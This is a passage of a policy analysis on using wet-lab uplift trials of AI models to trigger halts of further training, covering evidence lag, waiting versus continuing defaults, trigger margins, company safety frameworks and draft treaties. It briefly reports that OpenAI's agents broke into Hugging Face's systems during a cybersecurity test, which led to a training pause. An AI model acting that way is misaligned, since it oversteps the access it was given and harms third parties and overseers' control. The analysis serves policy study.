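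The harder case is a trial of one company's closed model while other companies publish open ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a 2025 test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge relevant to biological risk. Leading open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. If open models stay that close, someone could publish an equivalent before an eight-month trial of a closed model ended. A halt rule would also have to bind open-weight developers, and take effect before they finished an equivalent model.

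### How early a result has to arrive

If a company's policy is to halt once a model passes the critical level, that model already exists when the company halts. Stelling and colleagues criticise one company's policy on this ground and ask for a credible plan to pause before critical capabilities appear. A halting rule based on uplift trials would therefore need a trial result from an earlier model before the first model at the critical level is finished.

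Let L be the evidence lag, and G the time between the end of the tested model's training and the end of training for the first model at the danger level. The halt is in time if L is smaller than G, regardless of how many harmless models the company finishes in between. This assumes that the tested model's uplift reaches the trigger level and that the rule binds whoever makes the first dangerous model.

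Imagine a company that finishes model A at the end of January. A wet-lab trial reports at the end of September, eight months later, and the uplift is above the trigger level. Model B would be the first model at the danger level. Three possible calendars for B show what the same result could do:

| B's training starts | B's training is due to end | G | Effect of the September result |
|---|---|---|---|
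| Start of November | End of March, next year | 14 months | Cancels B before training starts |
| Start of June | End of December | 11 months | Stops B four months into a seven-month run |
| Start of March | End of July | 6 months | Arrives two months after B is finished |

With a November start, the halt is as good as it can be, because the company has spent little on B and there is nothing to steal. The company will have to find another use for the chips it reserved, but that is easier than writing off a model.

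With a June start, L is still smaller than G, so the rule prevents the model from being finished. But the company has paid for four months of computing, and its managers can argue that three more months would turn the loss into a product. It has also saved checkpoints. A late checkpoint may have most of the finished base model's knowledge, and a thief could try to post-train it. If the run is halted midway, someone therefore has to decide what happens to the checkpoints, which isn't necessary if it is halted before it starts.

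If the trial starts in March, its result comes too late to stop B, which may have been on sale since August. The result can still lead the company to tighten B's safeguards and stop the next model. Because B's weights already exist, whether the rule has failed depends on how well the company has guarded them.

A faster trial improves all three outcomes. If the sessions began the day A was finished and the researchers handed over the primary outcome one month after the last session, L would be about three months. The result would arrive at the end of April, before B's training started in either the June or the November calendar. With a March start, the halt would still come two months into B's five-month run.

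Real developers may finish several models during one trial. Suppose a company finishes one every three months and a trial still takes eight. By the time the result on A arrives, the company has finished two successors and is a month from finishing a third. The halt is in time only if neither of the first two is at the danger level, so the first dangerous model must come at least three models after A. If the rule covers five companies, the same condition applies to every model that any of them finishes during the trial.

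Nobody knows G when they write the rule. Barnett says that people cannot tell what capabilities a system will have before training it, and might recognise a threshold only after passing it. He therefore recommends acting early and limiting training by computing power. Trials can still be useful, but how useful depends on how far uplift can jump from one model to the next. If uplift rises gradually, a trial of A gives some idea of how much time is left. If it can rise from small to dangerous in a single model, a trial of the previous model would be falsely reassuring. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial suggests that fairly large jumps are possible, since better advice alone might have roughly doubled the ratio for DNA assembly.

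### Whether novice trials are late by nature

Some people who work on biosecurity raise a separate objection, that novice uplift is a lagging signal, appearing only after the danger has arrived. On this view, a better model first helps people who already know some biology, and helps beginners later, once it is good enough to make up for what they don't know. Faster trials would not answer this objection, because a rule that waits for beginners to succeed would still take effect after more skilled people had already had dangerous help.

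Hong and colleagues offer some support for this, suggesting that models may have done better on benchmarks than in their laboratory because novices struggled to judge the models' answers. Past cases also give reason to worry about trained people. Members with graduate training led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

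There is little data on whether experience changes uplift. Hong and colleagues found no clear difference between participants with more and less biology experience on the cell-growing task. But the trial admitted only novices, and 84% of them scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so even the more experienced participants were beginners.

One reply to the objection is that there are many more beginners than experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a biological attack if they could. The expected number of attackers would be 200 among 200 million adults with no biology training, and 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. Helping beginners could therefore be much more dangerous than helping experts, even if it happens later. But the two rates may differ, and a trained attacker would probably do more damage per attempt. Many people also fall between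 the two groups. The United States awards about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences a year, so ten years of graduates come to roughly 1.3 million people, or 1.3 potential attackers at the same rate.

Experts may also have less to gain. According to the *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* review, specialists already have the basic competence, so a model would give them speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Saving three weeks doesn't change much if a specialist could already make a dangerous virus. An early gain matters most for people with some training who are stuck on a particular step.

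The delay between moderately trained people and complete beginners may be short. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and four others at SecureBio, separates the skills that people usually lump together as tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. It estimates that manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that following a whole protocol takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing a failure nobody has documented takes years. It argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. If so, a beginner could become moderately trained within months, and the model might supply some of the judgment they still lacked.

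These estimates draw on the writers' own laboratory experience, and the Active Site trial supports them only in part. Growing human cells was much easier for beginners than Hong and colleagues had expected, but few participants got through the other core tasks. However, the participants had no teacher, and a patient attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

The best reply is that the lateness comes from the choice of participants. A trial that recruited biology graduates would measure the group that benefits earlier, and a halt rule could set one trigger level for them and another for beginners. Whoever writes the rule would also have to decide whose uplift makes a model dangerous. If the main fear is that millions of people will gain an ability they lacked, novice uplift is the danger itself, not a late sign of it. If the fear is a small skilled group, a novice trial measures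 the wrong people, and speeding it up won't help.

Trials with skilled participants are harder to run. The METR researcher says that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define in novel research than on established protocols, and that such work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ widely from one another, so two small groups could be unequal from the start. One solution is to have each expert do one task with the model and a similar task without it, in random order, and compare the two results. This design needs fewer people, but the two tasks must be equally hard. It also underestimates uplift if experts who use the model first learn something from it that helps them on the second task.

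## Halting the next training run instead of the current one

A trial cannot stop the run that produced the model it tests, but its result can stop the training of that model's successors, which is called a next-run halt. For example, if a wet-lab trial of model A found uplift at the trigger level, the company could keep using A under stronger safeguards but could not train anything more capable. Whether the result arrives before the first dangerous model is trained depends largely on what the company is allowed to do during the trial.

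### Two defaults

A rule can let the company keep training new models by default until a trial gives a bad result, or it can require the company to wait until its latest model has passed a trial before starting a larger run.

Suppose a trial takes eight months to produce results and a training run takes four. A company starts each run as soon as the last one ends, and starts a trial of each model the day it finishes training it. The company then finishes a new model every four months.

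| Month | Continue default | Wait default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A finished | A finished |
| 4 | B finished | Waiting |
| 8 | C finished; A's result | A's result; B's training starts |
| 12 | D finished; B's result | B finished |
| 16 | E finished; C's result | Waiting |
| 20 | F finished; D's result | B's result; C's training starts |
| 24 | G finished; E's result | C finished |

Suppose B is the first model to reach the trigger level. Under the continue default, its result arrives in month 12, when the company has already finished C and D, which are probably more capable than B. Any bad result under this default arrives after two more models are finished, because the lag is as long as two runs. Under the wait default, B's result arrives in month 20, when the company has trained B but no successors.

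Under the wait default, the company finishes a new model every 12 months instead of every four. In two years it finishes two models after A, compared with six under the continue default. The delay is greater if training runs overlap. A company that finishes a model every four months from overlapping seven-month runs would have to wait 15 months between models.

The continue default gets worse if the researchers can run only one trial at a time. They would test A, then C, then E, so the first bad result would be C's in month 16, when D and E would already exist. Shorter trials help under both defaults. With a three-month lag, each result arrives a month before the next model is due, so even under the continue default the company never finishes a successor before seeing the previous model's result. Under the wait default, it would finish a model every seven months.

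A less obvious weakness of waiting is that the company can buy more chips in the meantime. A company that keeps to Epoch AI's fivefold annual growth in computing power and trains every four months uses about 1.7 times as much for each model as for the last. A company that waits a year between models could increase its computing power fivefold in one step. Its model B, trained in month 12, would be as large as the other company's model D, but it would have only A's result, while the other company would also have B's. A wait default therefore needs a limit on the size of each step. If each model could use at most twice the computing power of the last model that passed, a company training once a year could only double its computing power annually.

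A compromise would let the company do base training during the trial but not post-training. If base training takes three of the four months, B would be ready nine months after A instead of 12. But an untested base model would then sit on the company's servers for five months, and someone could steal it.

### The case for each default

Barnett argues that avoiding the training of dangerous models would be far less burdensome than containing them afterwards. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which takes more invasive measures. Barnett is a co-author of that paper, so the two sources are not independent. The paper mainly addresses AI that escapes human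 control, but the reasoning also applies to a model that could help people make a pathogen.

The case for the continue default is that the losses from waiting are certain, while the danger may turn out to be small. A company under a wait default would have held off its next training run for eight months to learn from the Active Site trial that mid-2025 models gave beginners little help. Waiting would also delay every other use of the next model, most of which have nothing to do with biology.

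Waiting could also let competitors catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a single eight-month wait would use up that lead. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. This is a strong objection to making one company or country wait by default, but a much weaker one if the rule binds everyone who could train a comparable model.

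The defaults differ most when a result is unclear, like Active Site's. A trigger level of 2 lay between its estimate and the top of its interval. The continue default, which requires proof of danger, would therefore let training continue, while the wait default, which requires proof of safety, would stop it. Under the continue default, a trial of that size would fail about two times in three to detect a model that doubled a beginner's odds of success. Under the wait default, it would block harmless models. If five people in each group had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1, but the top of the interval would have been about 3.3, still above the trigger level. A wait default needs much larger trials, or tasks that more beginners can complete, before any model could pass.

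People who write about treaties disagree in the same way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares two positions. Righetti, a researcher, assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and recommends tests that would unambiguously persuade them to pause development. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make biological weapons. Miotti and Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, would require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

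An uplift trial fits Righetti's purpose better because a large uplift is hard to explain away. A small one may only mean that the participants used the model badly. Righetti also argues that a model that cannot do the tasks in a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. For a while, then, easy tests could show that a model was safe, and trials could show that it was dangerous. The METR researcher says this has largely stopped working in biology, because models now beat experts on most of the benchmarks that companies once used to rule out risk. A wait default would therefore have to rely on trials, which are poor at proving safety.

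Under the continue default, a company loses nothing if a trial is slow, small or never happens. Under the wait default, every month of waiting costs it money, so it has good reason to pay for laboratories and staff in advance. The cost of a trial like Active Site's would be trivial compared with the cost of an idle year. But the company would also gain from a trial that is easy to pass, for instance one whose participants barely learn to use the model. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into satisfying any condition for lifting a limit, regardless of what the condition was meant to achieve. Under a wait default, someone other than the company should therefore choose the tasks and participants.

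### What counts as a new run

A company could get around a next-run halt by improving its models in ways that the rule doesn't count as a new run. The most important is further reinforcement learning on the same base model, which OpenAI reportedly planned after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A rule that counts only base training wouldn't cover this.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their limit for post-training existing models is a tenth of their limit for training new ones. A next-run halt could work similarly, but it would need to allow small updates, since a company that has just had a bad result will want to train the model to refuse more requests. One solution is to require a new trial once the total computing power a company has used to train a model since its last trial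 passes a set amount. Without a running total, the company could avoid a new trial by splitting one big run into ten small ones.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, is harder to catch. The new model can acquire much of the old one's ability with far less computing power, so a limit based on the size of the run would miss it. A sensible rule would give the new model the same status as the model it learned from. If that model had failed its trial, nobody could distil it, and if it had not been tested, the new model would count as untested too. To apply this rule, an enforcer would need to see the training data. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers would have to report all training code and data before any run above a modest size, which might be enough to show where the data came from. Smaller runs would not have to be reported,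 and 16 high-end chips could reach the reporting threshold in about a week.

Better tools can raise an old model's uplift without any training, which leaves no training run to halt. The remedy is to let a passing trial result expire. Researchers would test the old model again with the new tools, and if its uplift had risen to the trigger level, the company could not train a successor. Miotti (2023) allows for the same problem in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. His draft treaty recognises that developing or using a dangerous system will take less computing power over time, partly because of newly discovered prompting techniques.

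### When the rival's model had no trial

Suppose company X's model fails its trial, and company Y has a similar, untested model. Halting only X would give Y the market and do little for safety. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on how to stop AI systems already in use, Anthropic made a related argument when it contested a directive in 2026. It said that the bypass at issue was narrow and already known, that no harm had been shown, and that other public models had comparable capability. The last point is a good objection to halting one company, but under an industry-wide rule it would be a reason to halt the others as well.

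One trial result could set a limit on computing power for every developer. A developer could train a model without a trial of its own as long as it used no more computing power than the last model that passed. If the limit were strict, it would never rise, because nobody could build the larger model that had to pass next. The rule would need to let one or more developers go a limited amount above it and then wait for a result.

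The ceiling would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or about two over an eight-month trial. If the ceiling were set at the computing power that A used, a rival starting when A's result came out could therefore train a model noticeably better than A while staying under it. To hold capability steady, the enforcer would have to halve the ceiling on the day of the result and keep lowering it. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

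Computing power is also a poor guide to biological ability in particular. A developer that trained on many virology papers could stay under the ceiling and still make a more dangerous model than A, while one that removed all biology from its data could safely exceed it. One company's trial result is therefore reasonable grounds for a presumption about other companies' models of a similar size, which a developer could rebut with its own trial. It is much weaker evidence that everything under the ceiling is safe.

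A halt shared between companies became less far-fetched in September 2026. *The Law of Stop* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated capability checkpoints (agreed points of review). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

### Existing commitments and the pauses of 2026

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. Under the later *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, internal safety leaders review the safeguards and the company's leadership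 makes the final decision. Training can therefore continue at any level of capability if the leadership thinks the safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI applied the Critical rule in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after internal evaluations, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until the safeguards were ready. This resembles a wait default, since doubt was enough to slow the work. The confirmation took less than four weeks. OpenAI used automated benchmarks and had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and built working attacks. An uplift trial would have been unsuitable because the Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns what a model can do without human guidance.

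The longer interruption began after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather more evidence about the models' behaviour. It restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

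Of the events of 2026, this hold looks most like a next-run halt with a wait default. OpenAI stopped a larger run, learned from smaller ones and then went ahead. But the evidence was about whether the models stayed within their limits, not how much they helped people, and OpenAI set the standard, judged the evidence and lifted the hold itself. The hold was also short, whereas an eight-month trial that started on the day of the restart would not report until late April 2027.

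The company nonetheless reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no total. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated the computing cost of investigating the break-in alone at $4 million to $15 million.

Incidents and internal tests, not uplift trials, caused these decisions, as well as the second pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

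Anthropic once had a commitment closer to a next-run halt. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put these in place before reaching the next level. A wet-lab result could have helped Anthropic decide that a model had reached a level. But missing safeguards would have caused the pause, so a company with good safeguards could have kept training whatever the trial found.

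Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI's pauses later that year suggest that a company can stop on its own for a few weeks, but they don't show that it would stop for eight months, the length that matters for a wet-lab trial.

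Companies also change their voluntary rules faster than trials produce results. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists version 3.0 and four later versions, the latest dated 8 July, all published in under five months. OpenAI was revising its framework in August, when its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A trial could easily begin under one version of a policy and end under another. Anyone relying on a next-run halt would want the trial's result judged under the rule in force when the trial began.

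### Draft international agreements

Several people have published draft agreements to halt AI training, most of which would require no evidence that any particular model is dangerous. Miotti's draft treaty would ban the development of systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. States would also have to develop and regularly test emergency plans for stopping a run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. Evidence would matter only for lifting the ban, which an international agency could do if it obtained "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI safely.

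Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is somewhat below what developers used for models near the frontier in 2025. They would prefer to limit capabilities, but think capabilities are too hard to predict before training. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and an international technical body could ask for copies of the model during the run.

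An uplift trial could matter in that middle band. If monitoring pointed to "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body could pause one run or a whole class of runs, and pausing a class would halt the next run too. The draft sets no standard of proof for "worrisome", so a trial result, a benchmark score or an incident might each be enough. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body could also respond to a bad trial result by lowering the training limits immediately. That change would last only 30 days unless the council that governs the agreement, initially the United States and China, approved it, and either country could veto it.

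The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose depends more on evidence. Above a threshold of computing power, a network of government safety institutes would audit models, information security and company governance, and could pause development if the network found the risks unacceptable. An uplift trial would fit most naturally in this draft, as part of a model audit. But the paper describes evaluation as an immature science, and cites the UK's AI Security Institute as saying evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

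Less has been written about how a halt ends. Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that named specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. For AI, he imagines a limit on computing power that rises in steps as states meet agreed conditions. He suggests that a good condition should, most importantly, accurately reflect whether the risks have been dealt with, and should also leave states enough sovereignty, be easy to verify, and have a precedent.

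Outsiders could verify a passed uplift trial fairly well by checking the published protocol and the count of successes. But the trial measures only how much a model helps people with one kind of task, so it would be a poor measure of the risk in an agreement that is mainly about AI escaping human control. It would work better as one condition among several, useful mainly for keeping the limit where it is when the result is bad.

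Finke recommends a halt for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for continuing development safely. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a figure based on the shortest time taken to build a large data centre so far. Four months is half the time it took to get results from the Active Site trial. A state that gave notice on the day its new model entered a similar trial could leave the agreement four months before the result.

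## Setting the trigger below the dangerous level

If a next-run halt is triggered only when a trial finds uplift at the danger level, the tested model is already too dangerous, and any model the company finished during the trial is probably even more dangerous. The trigger level therefore has to be below the danger level, with a safety margin large enough to cover the progress the company makes before the halt takes effect.

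### How wide the margin has to be

The width depends on how much uplift grows from one model to the next and on how many new models the company will finish before the halt. Call each new, more capable model a generation. Then:

trigger level = danger level ÷ (growth per generation)ⁿ

Here n is the number of generations the company will finish before the halt takes effect. If n is 2 and each generation multiplies uplift by 1.5, the last model will have 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the uplift of the model that triggered the halt, so the trigger has to be the danger level divided by 2.25.

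Suppose, using invented numbers, that the danger level is an uplift of 4 over an internet-only group and that uplift grows by a factor of 1.5 per model generation. The trigger level is then 2.67 for a margin of one generation, 1.78 for two and 1.19 for three.

The count of generations starts from the last model that passes, which makes it easy to get wrong. Suppose the trigger is 2.67 and model A has an uplift of 2.6. A passes, so the company trains B, which has an uplift of 3.9, just below the danger level. If the company waits for B's result before training another model, the halt takes effect with only B finished. If it trains C during B's trial, C, with an uplift of 5.85, already exists when the halt takes effect. In that case, the company has finished two generations since the last pass, so the trigger should have been 1.78, which A would have failed. With eight-month trials and a new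 model every four months, a company that never waits finishes three generations since the last pass, so its trigger should be 1.19.

Every trial also has to use the same kind of control group, because the formula sets the trigger much too high if researchers measure each model against the previous one. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons avoids this by comparing a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023.

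Researchers would have to estimate the expected growth in uplift from earlier trials or smaller models, and the formula is very sensitive to that estimate. If uplift doubles with each generation, the trigger for two generations falls to 1, the uplift of a model that gives no help. Even a trial that found no uplift would then require a halt, so the rule would amount to a ban on further training. Doubling is plausible, since the reanalysis of the Active Site trial suggested that better advice alone might roughly double the ratio for DNA assembly.

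### The Active Site result against these triggers

Active Site's wet-lab trial had a pooled uplift estimate of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The table compares those figures with the invented triggers.

| Generations finished before the halt | Trigger level (invented) | Rule uses the estimate (1.42) | Rule uses the top of the interval (2.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.67 | No halt | No halt |
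| Two | 1.78 | No halt | Halt |
| Three | 1.19 | Halt | Halt |

With two generations, whether training halts depends on which figure the rule uses. With one generation, training continues whichever figure is used, but the top of the interval is only just below the trigger. If the expected growth had been 1.53 instead of 1.5, the trigger would have been 2.61, and a rule that used the top of the interval would have halted training. A company facing a halt would dispute a difference that small, so the danger level and the growth figure have to be fixed before the trial starts.

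With a margin of three generations, even the estimate is above the trigger, although Active Site's researchers concluded that the models had probably given only modest help. The rule would halt training because of how large uplift might be three models later, and the case for halting would depend mostly on the figure used for growth in uplift.

### The burden of proof

The choice of figure sets the burden of proof. A rule that uses the bottom of the interval halts training only when a trial has shown danger, while one that uses the top halts training unless the trial has ruled danger out. A rule that uses the estimate falls between them and halts training roughly when danger is more likely than not. The bottom of Active Site's interval was 0.74, so a rule that used it would have let training continue at all three triggers.

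Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as 5, and recruiting enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. At the 6.6% success rate of Active Site's internet group, that would take roughly 55 people in each group, fewer than the trial had. Detecting an uplift of 1.78 with the same reliability would take about 800 in each group. A safety margin makes trials larger and more expensive because they have to detect a smaller effect.

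Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, because a small trial will usually fail to find a difference even if one exists. They recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers set limits on the effect in advance and claim safety only if the data rule out an effect beyond them. For a halt rule, this amounts to continuing only if the top of the interval is below the trigger.

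The top of an interval is still a crude guide because it doesn't show how likely the danger is. An alternative is to estimate that probability. If Active Site's pooled result is roughly right and uplift grows by a factor of exactly 1.5 per generation, the next generation has about a 2.5% chance of exceeding an uplift of 4, and the one after has about a 24% chance. Uncertainty about growth would change both figures. Someone who thinks missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as halting a harmless one should halt when the probability is above one in 11, or about 9%, so they would allow one more generation but not two. If they thought it a hundred times as bad, the threshold would be about 1%, and they would not allow even the next generation.

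This also avoids counting the same caution twice. The margin covers growth and the interval covers measurement error, but a rule that combines a pessimistic growth figure with the top of the interval assumes both errors go the same way, which is much less likely than either alone. However, a probability is harder to write into a rule than a number of successes, and whoever calculates it has more room to adjust the answer.

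The margin has to allow for some measurement error in any case. Vaccaro and colleagues list two Anthropic planning trials that included Claude Sonnet 3.7. One found an uplift of 2.1 and the other 1.5. The trials may have differed in their participants or grading, but the gap between the results is almost as large as the growth assumed here for one generation.

### Precaution in 2025

AI companies have already acted on danger they could not rule out, but by adding safeguards rather than halting training. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests and began to require "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far" from its thresholds, according to its changelog.

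In May 2025, Anthropic could not make that case for Claude Opus 4, so it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), protections that include filters for dangerous questions and answers and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. Within a year, its models' scores on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments had risen from below those of world-class experts to comfortably above them.

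Anthropic's planning trials gave it further reason for concern. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, people with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the internet group. Those with Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 1.7 times as high, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic applied the filters only to Opus 4, which was a reasonable way to ration safeguards. But a halt rule that compared the top of the confidence interval with a trigger of 1.78 would probably have been triggered by both models, because the interval around a non-significant result of 1.7 generally extends well above 1.78.

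OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this but was taking a precautionary approach. It added the safeguards required at that level before the release.

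More recently, in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In a safety report published a day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself appear to meet the threshold, though this was uncertain.

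Anthropic's policy counts its threshold as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. A halt rule with a safety margin similarly relies on judging that current evidence implies a future model will reach the dangerous level. But Anthropic's threshold doesn't concern biology, and meeting it doesn't automatically trigger a halt. Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

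### Testing intervals and early-warning levels

The interval between tests matters as much as the length of a trial. If a company tests its models every six months and finishes a new one every three, it may finish an extra generation or two before a trial begins, and the trigger has to be lower to allow for them.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still that far from a threshold. The company also had to test at least every three months.

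Anthropic later abandoned both numbers. In October 2024, it reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It had instead relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The new policy replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect evaluation results. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work.

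The newest published version of the policy, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and sets no fixed testing interval or numerical buffer. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. For models it uses only internally, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. That deadline doesn't cover biological weapons, although the company will probably have the next model in a sequence for some time before releasing it.

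Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Below each level is an alert threshold, designed to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the company's next full assessment. The reasoning is the same as the formula's, without the numbers. Under the framework, the company may also test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress is so fast that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. In the formula, more frequent testing reduces the number of generations, and a lower alert threshold allows for faster growth.

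Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again before releasing a later version if the changes are substantial enough. It also checks after each post-training run whether the model's abilities have changed materially, but it sets no interval in months. Version 3.1 of its framework added Tracked Capability Levels for some risks, including biological weapons, to catch significant dangers at lower levels of capability.

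An alert leads to further assessment and a response plan, which may consist of safeguards. If the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it can update the alert threshold. That is sensible for a warning system but would be a serious weakness in a halt rule, because the company could raise the trigger after a model reached it. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

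The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to applying a safety margin to training itself. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk and include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty and change, but the code gives no figure for it. Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

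Under the code, developers should also choose trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life, such as a date or an amount of training compute, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. For their most capable models on the market, they generally have to update their safety report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. An uplift trial could supply evidence for any of these steps, but the developer chooses the tiers and the margin.

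### Halting harmless models

The main objection to a wide margin is that it halts training when the tested model is harmless and its successors might be too. Suppose a rule halts training at an uplift of 1.78 because its designers expected uplift to grow by a factor of 1.5 per generation, but the real factor is 1.1. The company would have needed nine more generations to reach the danger level of 4, so a wrong forecast would have deprived everyone of the other benefits of the models in between.

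Requiring proof of safety makes the problem worse, because companies now often cannot rule out danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google's safety summary did not rule out that its newest model had reached various thresholds. A rule that halted training whenever a threshold was in doubt could have stopped Anthropic in May 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google in 2026.

How much a developer loses by halting also depends on whether its competitors halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he favours slowing down. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic has postponed base training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety, though no incident prompted this.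 Amodei considers six weeks substantial, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He also wants a law that requires companies to assess risks before training begins and lets regulators block training, which would put much of the burden of proof on the developer.

The formula itself is less wasteful than the objection suggests. If uplift grows exactly as expected and the trial measures it accurately, the first model that the halt prevents is also the first dangerous one. In the example with a trigger of 2.67, A passed at 2.6, B failed at 3.9, and the halt prevented C, which would have reached 5.85. Needless halts come from overestimating growth or from measuring uplift imprecisely, and a larger trial can make the measurement more precise.

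For example, suppose a model gives no uplift and the rule compares the top of the interval with a trigger of 1.78. If 6.6% of the control group succeed, as in Active Site's internet group, the trial would need about 670 people per group to give that model an 80% chance of passing. If the task were one that 20% of beginners could complete without AI, about 190 per group would be enough. The easier task would still have to resemble the dangerous one, and it could not be much easier, because an uplift of 4 is impossible if more than 25% of the control group succeed.

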